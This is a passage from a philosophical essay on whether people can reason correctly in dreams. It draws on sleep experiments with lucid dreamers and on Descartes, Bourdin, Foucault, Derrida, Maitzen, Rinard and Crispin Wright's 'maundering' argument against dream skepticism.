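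Two experiments from 2026 used stricter methods. In *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people, nearly all of them frequent lucid dreamers. In the evening, each person worked on puzzles, each with its own soundtrack, until they had failed to solve four. The researchers then played the soundtracks of about half the unsolved puzzles during REM sleep. Participants who heard a soundtrack in a dream were supposed to work on its puzzle and sniff twice to signal that they were working on it.

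The next morning, people solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17% of the others. They may have dreamed more about puzzles they were already close to solving, so this doesn't show that dreaming helped. The soundtracks offer a better test because the researchers chose at random which ones to play. Participants solved 30% of the puzzles whose soundtracks were played and 22% of the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. The difference was larger (40% against 20%) among the 12 people whose dreams had followed the soundtracks, but the researchers singled out this group after seeing the results.

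Knowing they were dreaming didn't seem to help participants. They later solved one of the nine puzzles they remembered working on in lucid dreams, and six of the thirteen from non-lucid dreams. One lucid dreamer asked a friend in the dream how to do a puzzle, but the friend said she didn't know. The numbers are small, and the puzzles are a poor test of whether someone can follow an argument, because they required a sudden change of perspective, which careful effort may even prevent.

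Another participant dreamed that she found the puzzles on papers in a dresser and solved one. She "got like a little celebration", but on waking she couldn't say which puzzle it was. The next morning, she solved both of the puzzles whose soundtracks she had heard, and one more. Perhaps she had really solved one in her sleep, or she may have dreamed only the celebration, like the mathematician who dreams of having a proof and feels the excitement. Her success in the morning doesn't settle this, because she was awake and had four minutes for each puzzle.

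In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026), Bieth, Decat and colleagues gave people a riddle about a girl who throws a stone that lands in the sky. (She is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the diagram is called the sky.) Those who couldn't solve it either stayed awake for 90 minutes or took a nap, and then tried again. After staying awake, 4 out of 20 solved it, compared with 1 out of 20 after a nap without REM sleep and 5 out of 44 after a nap with REM sleep. These differences could easily be due to chance.

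The participants also rated how closely pairs of words were related, before and after the break. Compared with staying awake, REM sleep made distantly related words seem closer and weakened some strong associations that didn't help with the riddle. These changes might make a new idea more likely to occur to someone, but they wouldn't help that person tell whether the idea was correct. Making connections too freely may also make it easier to believe that a proof is complete.

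### Chess, algebra and scientific discoveries

People do report solving more demanding problems in dreams. In 1892, Charles Child of Wesleyan University asked 186 students whether they had ever done so, and a third said yes. Their examples included playing a game of chess and solving an algebra problem, according to American Scientist's *When the Answer Comes in a Dream* (2020). The article doesn't mention whether the algebra was correct or the chess moves legal, so the students may only have seemed to solve these problems, like the logicians who wake up to find that they have no proof.

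A solution from a dream is evidence of reasoning in the dream only if it still holds up after waking and the dreamer reached it by reasoning while asleep. The first condition is much easier to check. If a student dreams that the solution to 2*x* + 5 = 17 is 6, they can confirm on waking that 6 is right, but not that they subtracted 5 and divided by 2 in the dream. A guess or a memory could have produced the same dream. A complete list of moves from a chess game would be better evidence, because each move has to suit the position created by the earlier ones, although the dreamer might be replaying a game they had seen.

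Accounts of famous discoveries in dreams often leave it unclear when the thinking took place. In 1989, Margie Profet dreamed of a cartoon of a woman's body in which menstrual blood carried away small black triangles. Her cat woke her, and while half awake she thought that the triangles were pathogens and that carrying them away was the reason for menstruation. The explanation therefore came to her after the dream, and she then spent three years developing it.

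The chemist August Kekulé said he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that took its tail in its mouth. Two historians accused him of inventing the dream, though Barrett reports that others have answered much of their case. Even if he had the dream, it gave him only an image, and someone still had to check that a ring structure fit the chemistry. Otto Loewi is a somewhat better example of reasoning in a dream, since he is supposed to have dreamed the experiment that showed nerves pass on signals chemically. But an experiment can be worth trying even if the person who thought of it was reasoning badly. A proof has to be valid, so Descartes's remark that a geometer might discover one while asleep demands better reasoning from the dreamer than any of these stories do.

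### The prefrontal cortex

Many researchers attribute dreamers' poor judgment to changes in the brain. During REM sleep, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, part of the front of the brain, is less active than during waking, while some visual areas are more active. American Scientist describes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as involved in deliberate action and in evaluating what is logical. Together, these changes would explain why dreamers rarely question the many things they see.

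Domhoff (2023) calls the ways in which dreaming falls short of waking thought "cognitive insufficiencies", and attributes them to the relative inactivity of brain regions that are active during the day. His examples include the lack of memories of particular events. This would help Leite, who relies on dreams lacking such memories to tell that he is awake. Domhoff (2011) discusses a network of brain regions that is active when people's minds wander and partly active in REM sleep. On this account, dreaming has something in common with an ordinary state in which people think loosely but haven't lost their reason.

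Stumbrys and colleagues note that the areas people use for arithmetic, in the parietal lobes and the left frontal lobe, are also less active in REM sleep. That fits the poor results of the dream characters. But reduced activity doesn't rule out arithmetic, since some of the sleepers in the 2021 experiment could evidently subtract. Konkoly and colleagues allow that reduced prefrontal activity may limit what dreamers can do, but maintain that many advanced abilities remain available.

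The brain evidence therefore makes it more plausible that dreamers reason badly, but it doesn't show how badly. The measurements compare waking with REM sleep in general, which includes both sensible and ridiculous dreams. The same area also contributes to several abilities, so lower activity there doesn't show whether a dreamer will get a step wrong, lose track of the argument or fail to notice something absurd. To find that out, researchers have to give dreamers tasks.

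### From lucid dreams to ordinary ones

Lucid dreamers are the easiest dreamers to give tasks to, but their reasoning may not be typical. They have noticed that they are dreaming, so they can notice oddities at least to that extent. Studies with brain electrodes have also found more activity of certain kinds in the frontal and parietal regions during lucid REM sleep than during ordinary REM sleep. Stumbrys and colleagues suggest that lucid dreamers may therefore be better at arithmetic than other dreamers.

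Lucid dreamers' correct answers are strong evidence that some people can reason while asleep. They are also a reason to treat critical reflection as at most a fallible sign of being awake, as Grundmann does. But they can't show how often ordinary dreamers reason correctly, because lucid dreamers aren't representative of dreamers in general.

The mistakes of lucid dreamers may be more informative about ordinary dreams than their successes. If someone who knows they are dreaming can still believe that 8 is as much as 10, then an ordinary dreamer can probably believe it too. This isn't certain, because attempting a task in a lucid dream may be distracting in a way that ordinary dreaming is not. Lucid and ordinary dreaming also aren't completely separate. Konkoly and colleagues mention that a person can be lucid one moment and convinced they are awake the next.

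A little direct evidence comes from ordinary sleepers. In 2019, Strauss and Dehaene played spoken equations to people and recorded their brain activity. When the participants were awake and paying attention, their brains responded differently to correct and incorrect equations. This difference mostly disappeared in REM sleep and in the N2 stage of non-REM sleep, and Strauss and Dehaene concluded that sleepers lose the ability to calculate the result. But the sleepers may have been able to calculate and just not paid attention to the equations. Plenty of people who are awake would ignore a voice reciting equations if they were busy with something else, as dreamers usually are.

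Konkoly and colleagues asked 379 questions of people in REM sleep who neither signaled that they were lucid nor reported it afterward. They received one correct answer, one wrong answer, 11 unclear responses and no response to the other 366. The correct answer shows that a person can do a sum in a dream without knowing that it is a dream. Most of the people who didn't respond may never have heard the question, so their silence shows very little about how well they were reasoning.

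## Whether dream doubt reaches reason or only the senses

Descartes thought that dreams cast doubt on what we learn through the senses but not on arithmetic. If he was right, a mathematician who wonders whether she is dreaming has reason to doubt that her desk and paper are real, but not that her proof is valid. One of his first critics, the Jesuit Pierre Bourdin, thought that she should doubt the proof too.

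### Arithmetic and geometry in dreams

In the First Meditation, Descartes compares dreams to paintings. A painter who invents a satyr combines parts of real animals, and even one who invents something completely new has to use real colors. Similarly, the hands and heads in a dream may be imaginary, but Descartes thinks they must be made of simpler things that are real, such as shape, number, place and time. He concludes that dreams make physics, astronomy and medicine doubtful, because these study composite things. Arithmetic and geometry study only the simplest things, and hardly depend on whether these exist in nature. So two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, and a square has no more than four sides.

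Two and three make five whether a person is awake or asleep, but it doesn't follow that a sleeping person will add them correctly. They also make five when someone is too drunk to add them. To protect his reasoning, Descartes needs the further claim that a dreamer can still see that two and three make five.

Descartes comes closer to this claim at the end of the Fifth Meditation, where he says that anything evident to his understanding is true even if he is sleeping. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he gives the example of a geometer who discovers a new demonstration while asleep, and he thinks being asleep would not make it less true. But the *Discourse* also says that our reasoning is never as clear or complete in sleep as when we are awake. That "never" is hard to reconcile with the geometer example, because a demonstration has to be complete.

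The laboratory evidence supports a weaker version of his view. People can sometimes, but not always, do simple arithmetic in dreams. One sleeper solved a sum while dreaming of a beeping lamp, but in another dream 8 was worth as much as 10.

Descartes needs the stronger version because he doesn't conclude that he is awake until the end of the *Meditations*. By then he has already argued that he exists, that God exists and is no deceiver, and that there are bodies. His coherence test for being awake also relies on God. If dreaming could spoil his reasoning, it could have spoiled his proof of God, and he couldn't rely on that proof to show that he isn't dreaming. His argument therefore requires that he can reason properly even if he is asleep the whole time.

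Descartes later doubts arithmetic, but only by supposing that God might deceive him. In the Third Meditation he calls this reason for doubt very slight, and he can't maintain the doubt while he is thinking about two and three. He never suggests that sleep alone could make him add them wrongly.

### Why Descartes sets madness aside

Just before he turns to dreams, Descartes considers mad people who insist that they are kings when they are beggars, that they are wearing purple when they are naked, or that they are made of glass. He quickly dismisses them, saying that he would seem just as mad if he followed their example. But he takes dreams seriously when he remembers that in his sleep he has the same experiences as these people have when awake, or even stranger ones. If dreams are as strange as madness, it is puzzling that he thinks only dreams are worth considering.

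Harry Frankfurt offers an explanation of why Descartes can suppose that he is dreaming but not that he is mad. In *Demons, Dreamers, and Madmen* (1970), he reads Descartes as examining policies for accepting beliefs, such as trusting the senses when conditions are good, and asking whether each is a reasonable way to reach certainty. To do this, Descartes must be able to tell reasonable judgments from unreasonable ones. Frankfurt thinks mad people lack this ability, and the original French translation calls them *insensés*, people who have lost their reason. Descartes could not trust his own examination of the policies if he supposed that he was mad, but he can continue it while supposing that he is dreaming, even though he may be wrong about the fire and the robe.

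This explains why Descartes would want to exclude madness, but it doesn't justify keeping dreams. A naked beggar who believes he is a king in purple is wrong about what is in front of him, just like a dreamer. And a dreamer who accepts that he is his own father weighs evidence as badly as the beggar does. If dreams can reproduce the bad judgment of mad people as well as their false experiences, then by keeping dreams Descartes lets in the bad judgment that Frankfurt says he had to exclude.

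Another possible explanation is that Descartes blames madness on vapors that cloud the brain. To suppose he was mad in this way, he would have to suppose he had a brain, and he is about to doubt that he has a body at all. But supposing that he is dreaming also requires him to suppose he has a body, since he pictures himself lying naked in bed.

The passage became famous again because of a dispute between two French philosophers. In *History of Madness* (1961), Michel Foucault argued that Descartes rules out the possibility of his own madness without answering it, on the ground that someone who is thinking cannot be mad. Dreams remain a reason for doubt, on Foucault's reading, because a person can think while dreaming. He saw this exclusion of madness as the philosophical counterpart of the confinement of mad people in institutions in seventeenth-century France.

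Jacques Derrida disagreed in a 1963 lecture, *Cogito and the History of Madness*. He thought Descartes dismisses madness only on behalf of an imagined reader untrained in philosophy, who protests that one would have to be mad to doubt one's own hands. Descartes humors this reader for a moment and then offers dreams instead. As Lain (2015) explains, dreams are as eccentric as madness, but everybody has them. Derrida also thought they deceive us more thoroughly, because a dreamer may be wrong about everything he senses, while a mad person is wrong about only some of it. On his reading, Descartes brings madness back when he imagines an evil spirit who could deceive him even about mathematics.

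In a reply published in 1972, Foucault argued that the text has only one speaker, a meditator who tries out different positions and changes as he does so. Lain considers this Foucault's main point. Foucault added that the meditator can try out dreaming. Descartes remembers his dreams, becomes so bewildered that he almost believes he is asleep, and continues to meditate. He could not try out madness in the same way, because it would disqualify him from meditating. According to Lain, Foucault also maintained that Derrida's objection proved his own point, but gave no argument for this.

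Foucault and Derrida disagree about madness, but both agree with Frankfurt that a dream as such does not threaten the intellect. Some people can continue an inquiry while they dream, but that does not mean they can conduct it well. Tomasik, for example, went on thinking when he saw the sign about hay, but he reached the wrong conclusion.

### The clock that struck one four times

In his objection to Descartes, given in Latin in *Œuvres de Descartes*, Bourdin asks whether Descartes has never had the common experience of finding something clear and certain in a dream and later discovering that it was doubtful or false. He adds that it is prudent never to trust completely anything that has deceived us even once. Descartes had used this maxim against the senses, and Bourdin uses it against the feeling of certainty.

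He gives the example of a man he knew who was half asleep when a clock struck four. The man counted "one, one, one, one", found this absurd, and cried out that the clock must be mad because it had struck one o'clock four times.

Descartes imagined a sleeper whose senses deceive him but whose arithmetic is sound. Bourdin's drowsy man, by contrast, correctly heard the clock strike four times but failed to add up the strokes. He noticed the absurdity, but blamed the clock for it.

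Bourdin thinks a dreamer can believe anything, however absurd, and even congratulate himself on discovering it, like the dreamer who is delighted with a new whole number.

He also anticipates the reply that some things are too certain to seem doubtful, even to people who are dreaming or mad. He answers that if absurd things can seem certain to such people, then things that are certain can seem doubtful or false to them. Someone in a dream might feel sure that two and three do not make five.

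Descartes answers that he doesn't remember ever having thought of this reply, even in a dream. He does hold that anything a person clearly and distinctly perceives is true, even if that person is dreaming or mad. But he grants that only prudent people can correctly distinguish what they perceive in this way from what merely seems clear to them. He refused in the First Meditation to follow the example of mad people, but he now allows that one of them could have a clear and distinct idea.

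Michael Moriarty, who translated and edited Descartes, suggests that this may be the only telling objection Bourdin makes. Descartes's reply does avoid contradiction, because he uses "clearly perceive" the way most people use "see". Nobody can see a fire that isn't there, though they can seem to, and on his usage nobody can clearly perceive something false. So the drowsy man is not a counterexample. He only seemed to perceive clearly that the clock had struck one four times.

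But this makes clarity much less useful as a test. If a person can merely seem to perceive something clearly, she has to know whether she really does, and Descartes says only that prudent people can tell. His answer resembles the asymmetry reply. The mistakes of imprudent people don't show that prudent people make them too, but they give each of us a reason to ask whether we are being prudent, which is hard to judge when half asleep.

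Proofs raise a further difficulty because they take time. In the Fifth Meditation, Descartes observes that he can't doubt a proof about triangles while he is concentrating on it, but he can doubt it later, when he remembers only that he once found it clear. He thinks that knowing God exists removes this later doubt, as long as he remembers that he perceived the proof clearly. A dreamer may not meet that condition. Someone who dreams of *having proved* a theorem seems to remember perceiving a proof that she never perceived. God's honesty might guarantee the truth of whatever she clearly perceived, but not that she clearly perceived anything.

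Some recent philosophers also think dreams affect more than the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andy Clark's 2005 discussion of the *Matrix* films, in which people live in a computer simulation without knowing it. In some respects, their situation is what Clark calls "industrial-strength deception", in which the simulation gives them false experiences just like waking ones but their intellects work normally. In other respects, it is more like a dream, with bizarre shifts and compromised reasoning.

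Suppose a deceiver wants to convince Schwitzgebel that he is losing at chess. If Schwitzgebel's mind is working normally, the deceiver has to supply good moves, because he may check them. If the deceiver can also dull his judgment, a vague impression of losing will do. The skeptic therefore doesn't need dreams to be able to copy every waking experience, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the dream argument requires this. A poor copy with gaps is enough if the dreamer can't tell that it is poor.

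### In what sense dream doubt outruns solipsism

Schwitzgebel and Moore say only that "genuine" dream doubt might include doubt about one's rational capacities. They give no argument, but a natural one would be:

1. If I might be dreaming now, then I might be in any of the states that dreamers are in.
2. Some dreamers reason badly without noticing.
3. So if I might be dreaming now, I might be reasoning badly without noticing.

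Descartes could reject the first step. Because he is conducting an exercise, he can choose to suppose that he is having a dream in which he reasons well. This seems fair, but someone who really suspects that she is dreaming can't choose what sort of dream it is. If she has noticed that her watch is melting, for example, she has to consider all the dreams in which watches melt, including those in which she couldn't add two and three. So doubt about reasoning comes with a genuine suspicion that one is dreaming, but not with every philosophical use of dreams.

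It is less clear what it means for this doubt to "outrun" solipsism, since a person can have either doubt without the other.

Suppose that nothing exists except one stream of experience, which belongs to an excellent mathematician. In her head, she proves that no finite list contains all the prime numbers. She multiplies all the primes on the list together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. This proof is as good as it would be if other people existed. If she begins to suspect that she is alone in the universe, she has no obvious reason to doubt it.

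Another mathematician might be in an ordinary hospital room, where a nurse has given her a drug that makes mistakes feel like insights. She sees a bed, a chair and the nurse, and all of them are there. When the nurse asks her for 17 × 6, she says 92 and is completely sure of it, though the answer is 102. If the nurse then tells her about the drug, she has a good reason to doubt her arithmetic but no particular reason to doubt that the chair is there.

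So neither doubt includes the other. (Susanna Rinard has argued that doubt about the world ought to spread to one's reasoning, but even if she is right, a person could be in either of these situations without being in the other.)

The claim is more plausible if "outrun" refers to what a person has left to argue with. The solitary mathematician can still use logic and evidence to work out whether anything else exists, but the drugged mathematician can't safely use either, even to work out whether the drug has worn off. Schwitzgebel and Moore, whose experiments are useful to the solitary mathematician but not the drugged one, acknowledge that nobody can defeat a skeptic who demands proof of every premise.

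Their experiments depend on Schwitzgebel's arithmetic throughout, including the long division, the probabilities, and most of the margins of error in his graphs. If his arithmetic had been failing badly, any of these calculations could have been wrong, and he could not have reliably found out by doing more arithmetic.

The spreadsheet agreed with his long division for 38 of the 40 numbers. If his answers had been no better than coin tosses, they would have agreed this often less than once in a billion tries. This is strong evidence that he could divide, at least for a person who can compare two columns of words. Seeing that "prime" matches "prime" is much easier than long division, so this could reassure someone worried only about long division. But Schwitzgebel and Moore are talking about *basic* rational capacities, and a person who has lost those might count "prime" next to "nonprime"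 as a match.

Schwitzgebel estimates about a 0.1% chance that he is dreaming. Even if every dreamer reasoned hopelessly, this would add only about 0.1 percentage points to his doubt about any particular calculation. His ordinary mistakes give him about fifty times as much reason for doubt, since he got 2 of the 40 numbers, or 5%, wrong by hand.

However, he can reduce the chance of an ordinary mistake by repeating the calculation. If he is wrong 5% of the time and his mistakes are independent, the chance that he gets it wrong three times in a row is 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01%. Repetition would barely reduce the 0.1% if a dreamer who accepted a wrong answer once would accept it every time. So the possibility of dreaming hardly matters for a hasty calculation, but it could account for most of the doubt that remains about one he has checked three times.

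### What a dreamed proof is worth

Suppose that Descartes's geometer has never seen a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and dreams one. She draws a line through the top corner of the triangle, parallel to the base. This line makes an angle with each of the two sides, and these angles equal the angles at the base. Together with the angle at the top, they make a straight line, which is two right angles. The proof is valid, but it isn't obvious that she knows the theorem while she is asleep.

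A person can believe a mathematical truth without knowing it, as Sosa's example of 22 + 22 = 44 shows. A valid proof isn't enough for knowledge either, because the person may not be following it.

It is better to ask what she would have done with a bad proof. Suppose someone in the dream had told her that the two angles beside the top corner always add up to one right angle. If she would have objected, she was really following the argument, and it is hard to see what she lacked that a waking geometer has. If she would have accepted this, she was lucky that her dream contained the right steps, and she didn't know the theorem even though everything she thought about the triangle was true.

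Descartes therefore seems to be right that being asleep doesn't by itself prevent someone from knowing a theorem. But Bourdin is also right that the dreamer's sense of clarity doesn't show that she knows it, because she could feel the same whether or not she would have caught a mistake. If she would have caught it, she knows the theorem but may be unable to vouch for that knowledge. This is possible only if people can know something without knowing that they know it. Many philosophers think they can, and so reject the step from K*p* to KK*p*. Anyone who accepts that step will say that she doesn't know the theorem until she wakes up.

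A dreaming geometer's ability to catch mistakes might also come and go. If she could easily have lapsed during the proof, she could easily have ended up just as sure of something false, so her belief may not be safe in Sosa's sense. A waking geometer can lose concentration too, but presumably less often.

Once she wakes up, she can check the steps if she remembers them. It no longer matters that they came from a dream, just as it wouldn't matter if she had found them on a scrap of paper in the street.

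If she remembers only that she proved the theorem, it matters a great deal that she was dreaming. People often rely on memories of this kind, and many who know that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles have forgotten why. But such a memory is only as reliable as the person's judgment at the time. Suppose that one in fifty dreams of proving something contains a valid proof. On waking, with no other evidence, she should be only 2% confident that her proof was valid, even if she would have felt completely certain in every such dream.

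## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning defeats itself

A mathematician who has read about dreamed proofs may trust her own proof a little less, since she might be dreaming. But if dreaming could impair her judgment of the proof, it could also impair her judgment of this argument for doubting it.

Several philosophers think that doubts like hers undermine themselves. If these philosophers are right, perhaps she can dismiss the doubt without first finding out whether she is awake. But a doubt may still be correct even if nobody can hold it steadily.

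### Facts about dreams that one may have dreamed

G. E. Moore objected that dream skeptics can't consistently claim to know that dreams have occurred, because if they are dreaming, they may only be dreaming that dreams have occurred. Carol White and Thomas Gillespie replied in 1982 that anyone who dreams this is having a dream, so at least one dream has occurred.

In *A Dilemma for Skeptics*, Maitzen (2010) offers a version of Moore's objection that avoids this reply. He asks in what sense the skeptic thinks we might be dreaming.

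The skeptic may mean only that error is logically possible. Maitzen thinks this is harmless, because most of us claim only fallible knowledge of the world, which is compatible with that possibility. There is nothing odd about saying "I could have been mistaken about that, but I'm not."

Or the skeptic may mean that we could really be dreaming, whereas being a brain in a vat is not a real possibility. This makes the worry more serious, but the skeptic now relies on facts about the world, such as the fact that people have convincing dreams and are wrong about their surroundings while dreaming. We learned these facts by waking up and noticing the difference. If nobody can ever tell that they are awake, and so nobody has justified beliefs about the world, then nobody has justified beliefs about dreams either.

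Maitzen considers several ways the skeptic might avoid the problem. The skeptic could borrow the common-sense belief that people dream and derive skepticism from it. But common sense also includes the belief that we can often tell when we are awake, so a defender of common sense can reject the skeptic's other premise. The skeptic could instead claim only that convincing dreams are compatible with the laws of nature, but a skeptic has no justified beliefs about those laws. The skeptic also can't ask other people what happened a moment ago, since they may be part of the dream.

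The same problem affects signs of being awake. In a cartoon, Batman concludes that he is dreaming because he can't read a newspaper. Maitzen (2012) points out that a skeptic could treat Batman's theory about why dreamers can't read as part of the dream.

Schwitzgebel replied to the charge of self-defeat in 2014. His own doubt that he is awake is small and rests on just the sort of evidence Maitzen has in mind. He grants that if he might be dreaming, he should trust his memories of dream research a bit less, and adjust his doubt accordingly. But this doesn't entitle him to be certain that he is awake. He was confident that dreams are hard to tell from waking life, and now he is less sure, which still leaves room for doubt. (He adds that the most radical ancient skeptics, such as Sextus Empiricus, may escape the charge altogether, because they need not claim that their doubt is justified.)

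He compares this to a vivid memory of meeting a demon ten minutes ago. The demon said she would flip a coin in five minutes and, if it came up heads, replace half his memories of the surrounding hour, possibly including his memory of their conversation, with false ones. If he trusts the memory, it gives him a reason to distrust his memories. If he doesn't trust it, he already distrusts at least one vivid memory. Either way, it wouldn't make sense to conclude that all his memories are fine.

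Larger doubts undercut themselves more, as a crude model shows. Suppose Schwitzgebel's evidence about dreams would justify a credence of *d* that he is dreaming if he really acquired that evidence, and no doubt if he only dreamed it. If *x* is his credence after he allows for the possibility that he only dreamed it, then *x* = *d*(1 − *x*), so *x* = *d*/(1 + *d*). If *d* is 0.1%, *x* is 0.0999%, a negligible adjustment, but if *d* is 100%, *x* is 50%. The model's assumptions favor Maitzen, because someone who has only dreamed the evidence is in fact dreaming.

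Maitzen's argument therefore seems good against someone who uses facts about dreams to conclude that we have no justified beliefs about the world, but it has little force against someone who uses them to support a doubt of one in a thousand.

### Arguments too long to hold in mind

In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard argues that skeptics about the world must end up doubting their own reasoning, and that this gives them a reason to stop being skeptics.

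She starts with a familiar skeptical argument. A person's evidence about the world is how it appears to them. It would appear the same if they were a bodiless brain in a vat, so the evidence doesn't favor either possibility, and neither is more believable to begin with. They therefore have no justification for thinking they aren't a brain in a vat. But they know that if they have hands, they aren't one, so they have no justification for thinking they have hands.

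Rinard argues that someone who accepts this has to go further:

1. Suppose the brain's creators could afford to keep it alive for only one minute, and filled it with false memories. The past would seem just the same. By the same argument, the skeptic has no justification for her beliefs about the past.
2. Much reasoning has too many steps to hold in mind at once. When she reaches the conclusion, she only seems to remember going through the earlier steps. If she can't trust her memory, she can't trust the conclusion.
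3. The argument that led her here, starting with the vat, is also too long to hold in mind at once. So if she accepts its conclusion, she has to believe that she shouldn't accept it.

She can't avoid the third step by saying she accepts the conclusion for some other reason. She can tell that she has no short argument for it in mind, and it is much too surprising to accept without an argument.

Rinard thinks it is irrational to hold a belief that one believes to be irrational. Her example is Randall, who concludes that his evidence definitely doesn't support expecting the stock market to return at least 8% a year. He expects it anyway, and invests his retirement savings. She acknowledges that some philosophers, including Williamson, have argued against related principles.

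Rinard doesn't think the skeptic can escape by suspending judgment about skepticism, because the skeptic must then also suspend judgment about whether long arguments justify anything. But the skeptic's reason for suspending judgment is a long argument. If the skeptic suspends judgment about that too, she has no grounds left for resisting the belief that she has hands when she sees them. Rinard concludes that rationality requires rejecting skepticism, since she thinks rationality can't forbid every attitude a person could take.

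Rinard also discusses someone who is just like us but can hold the whole argument in mind. This person could become a skeptic without their skepticism undermining itself. She isn't sure that they would, but she argues that even if they did, we shouldn't follow them, because the same belief would undermine itself in us. This may be good advice about what to believe. But if that person would be right, then skepticism is true and we have too little memory to believe it rationally, and it would be strange if that limitation let us keep our knowledge of the world.

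Rinard acknowledges that she doesn't try to identify the mistake in the skeptical argument. Janvid (2025), in *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism*, objects that she hasn't shown there is one, and distinguishes rational belief from justified belief. Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, also defends the skeptic against her. Rinard claims only that her argument could persuade skeptics who share her views on several other disputed questions, such as how reasoning depends on memory.

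Rinard's argument offers little comfort to someone who suspects that she is dreaming, as another of her examples shows. Candace carefully goes through a long argument, then learns that she has taken a drug that causes false memories. Rinard thinks Candace should suspend judgment about the conclusion. This doubt doesn't undermine itself, because Candace can hold the reasons for it in mind all at once. She took the drug, the drug causes false memories, and so she may never have gone through the argument. Someone who suspects that she is dreaming has equally short reasons for doubt, since she may be dreaming and dreamers sometimes seem to remember proofs they never had.

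### Wright's three constraints

Wright's 1991 paper turns doubt about reasoning against the dream skeptic in another way. He first sets three constraints on a good answer to a skeptical argument:

- It must not depend on anything peculiar to knowledge, because it has to protect justified opinion too.
- It must not rely on showing that the skeptic's conclusion is unstable or that the premises clash. That would be enough to beat an opponent in a debate, but Wright doesn't think there is a real opponent. We face a paradox, in which plausible premises seem to lead to an unacceptable conclusion, and we need to know why the argument seemed convincing.
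- It must not rely on showing that the skeptic's premises lack support. The skeptic could retreat to the claim that we have no justification for denying them, which is hardly less worrying. Wright's way of putting this is that the skeptic needs only a draw.

Rinard's argument would not satisfy the second constraint, and she doesn't intend it to, since she wants to persuade an actual skeptic.

Wright states the dream argument in terms of warrant, his notion of having sufficient reason for a belief with no hidden flaw in how one came to hold it. Let W(*p*) mean that a person has a warrant for *p* available in her present state, and let D mean that she is dreaming. The argument has two premises:

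- She has no warrant for believing that she isn't dreaming. In symbols, not W(not D).
- Let *p* be anything for which she could get a warrant only by perceiving. She has a warrant for believing that if she has a warrant for *p*, she isn't dreaming. In symbols, W(if W(*p*), then not D).

The argument also uses two rules. Under transmission, a person with a warrant for some claims can also have one for whatever follows from them. Under iterativity, a person with a warrant for a belief can also have a warrant for thinking that she has that warrant.

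Suppose W(*p*). Iterativity gives W(W(*p*)). By Transmission, this and the second premise give W(not D), which contradicts the first premise. So she has no warrant for *p*, or for anything else she could learn only by perceiving.

Wright constructs the same argument about reasoning. If dreaming ruled out competent reasoning just as it rules out perceiving, the argument would show that nobody can get a warrant for anything by reasoning. But people can accept the second premise only by reasoning, so they would have no warrant for it, although the premise is that they do. The two premises therefore can't both be true, and the original premises look doubtful too, since they seemed to have the same support.

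Wright then notices a flaw in his own reply. Dreaming always excludes perceiving, because the two have different kinds of causes. But dreams in which people accept nonsensical proofs show only that dreaming sometimes disrupts reasoning. We don't find it absurd to suppose that we are dreaming and can still work out what follows.

### Maundering

Wright repairs the argument by inventing a state, which he calls "maundering", that disables reasoning as thoroughly as dreaming disables perceiving. Everything seems normal to someone who is maundering, but the state necessarily excludes the causes of perceiving and those of competent reasoning.

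Whether someone is reasoning depends partly on what causes their thoughts. Wright gives the example of a person who goes through a sophisticated proof under hypnosis with complete confidence. This person can understand each thought but can't follow how one leads to the next. Each line comes to mind because of the hypnotist's suggestion, not because the person sees that it follows. So someone who doesn't follow a proof could have exactly the same thoughts as someone who does.

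This matters for the suggestion that a mathematician could recognize a real proof by its lack of gaps. She might be maundering even if every lemma is present and correct. Wright doesn't claim that any dreams are like this, although he thinks it "does not seem unlikely" that some are.

Wright can now construct the argument about reasoning without the flaw. The first premise is that nobody has a warrant for thinking they aren't maundering. The case for it is as good as in the dream argument, since people could be maundering through any test they try. The second premise follows from the definition of maundering. The two premises again contradict each other. Wright infers that the dream skeptic's kind of support can't be good enough, since it would equally establish two claims that can't both be true.

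A skeptic could still argue that neither side wins. Wright answers that if we have a warrant for thinking we aren't maundering, the skeptic must explain why we have none for thinking we aren't dreaming. He thinks the skeptic is unlikely to find such an explanation.

He also suggests why we conclude that people have no warrant for thinking they are awake. We assume that they must earn a warrant by doing something, such as carrying out a test, and any test might be dreamed. Perhaps they have a warrant without having earned it. *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright 2014) develops this idea of a warrant that consists neither in evidence nor in any cognitive achievement.

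Wright concludes that nobody can undermine our right to rely on our faculties by imagining an impairment that we couldn't detect. He doesn't claim to have shown that anyone has a warrant for thinking that they are awake.

### Wright's critics

Anthony Brueckner objects that Wright concedes too much to the skeptic at the start. Wright thinks that before I can learn anything from a pinch, I need a warrant for believing that I'm not dreaming it. Brueckner asks why I couldn't get that warrant at the same moment as the warrant for what I learn from the pinch. Stone similarly thinks that a wide-awake person learns at the same time that she is awake and that her evidence is good.

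O'Hara, in *Sceptical Overkill*, replies on the skeptic's behalf that the pinch supports only the conditional beliefs that if I'm not maundering, I pinched myself, and that if I pinched myself, I'm not maundering. I can accept both and still have no warrant for thinking that I pinched myself.

Duncan Pritchard doubts that, by Wright's own standards, there is a skeptical argument to answer. He adds that if there is one, Wright hasn't answered it adequately.

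In *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, Tymoczko and Vogel (1992) defend the skeptic about reasoning. The skeptic would be foolish to claim that reasoning warrants the belief that reasoning gives us no warrants. But the skeptic doesn't have to believe the premises of the skeptical argument. It is enough that people who trust reason are committed to them, because if the premises lead to a contradiction, those people have to resolve it.

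They also argue that Wright may be blaming the wrong part of the argument. He rejects the premises, but the rules could be at fault. Consider the statement "I do not have a warrant for this statement", and call it G:

1. Suppose I have a warrant for G. By Iterativity, I have a warrant for thinking that I have one.
2. But G is the claim that I have none, so by Transmission I also have a warrant for thinking that I have none.
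3. Nobody can have warrants for two contradictory beliefs, so I have no warrant for G.
4. That is exactly what G claims, and I have just proved it by logic. So I do have a warrant for G.

This is a contradiction, and it doesn't involve dreaming or maundering. All the ways to avoid it are controversial, and Wright would have to show that his argument survives whichever one he chooses.

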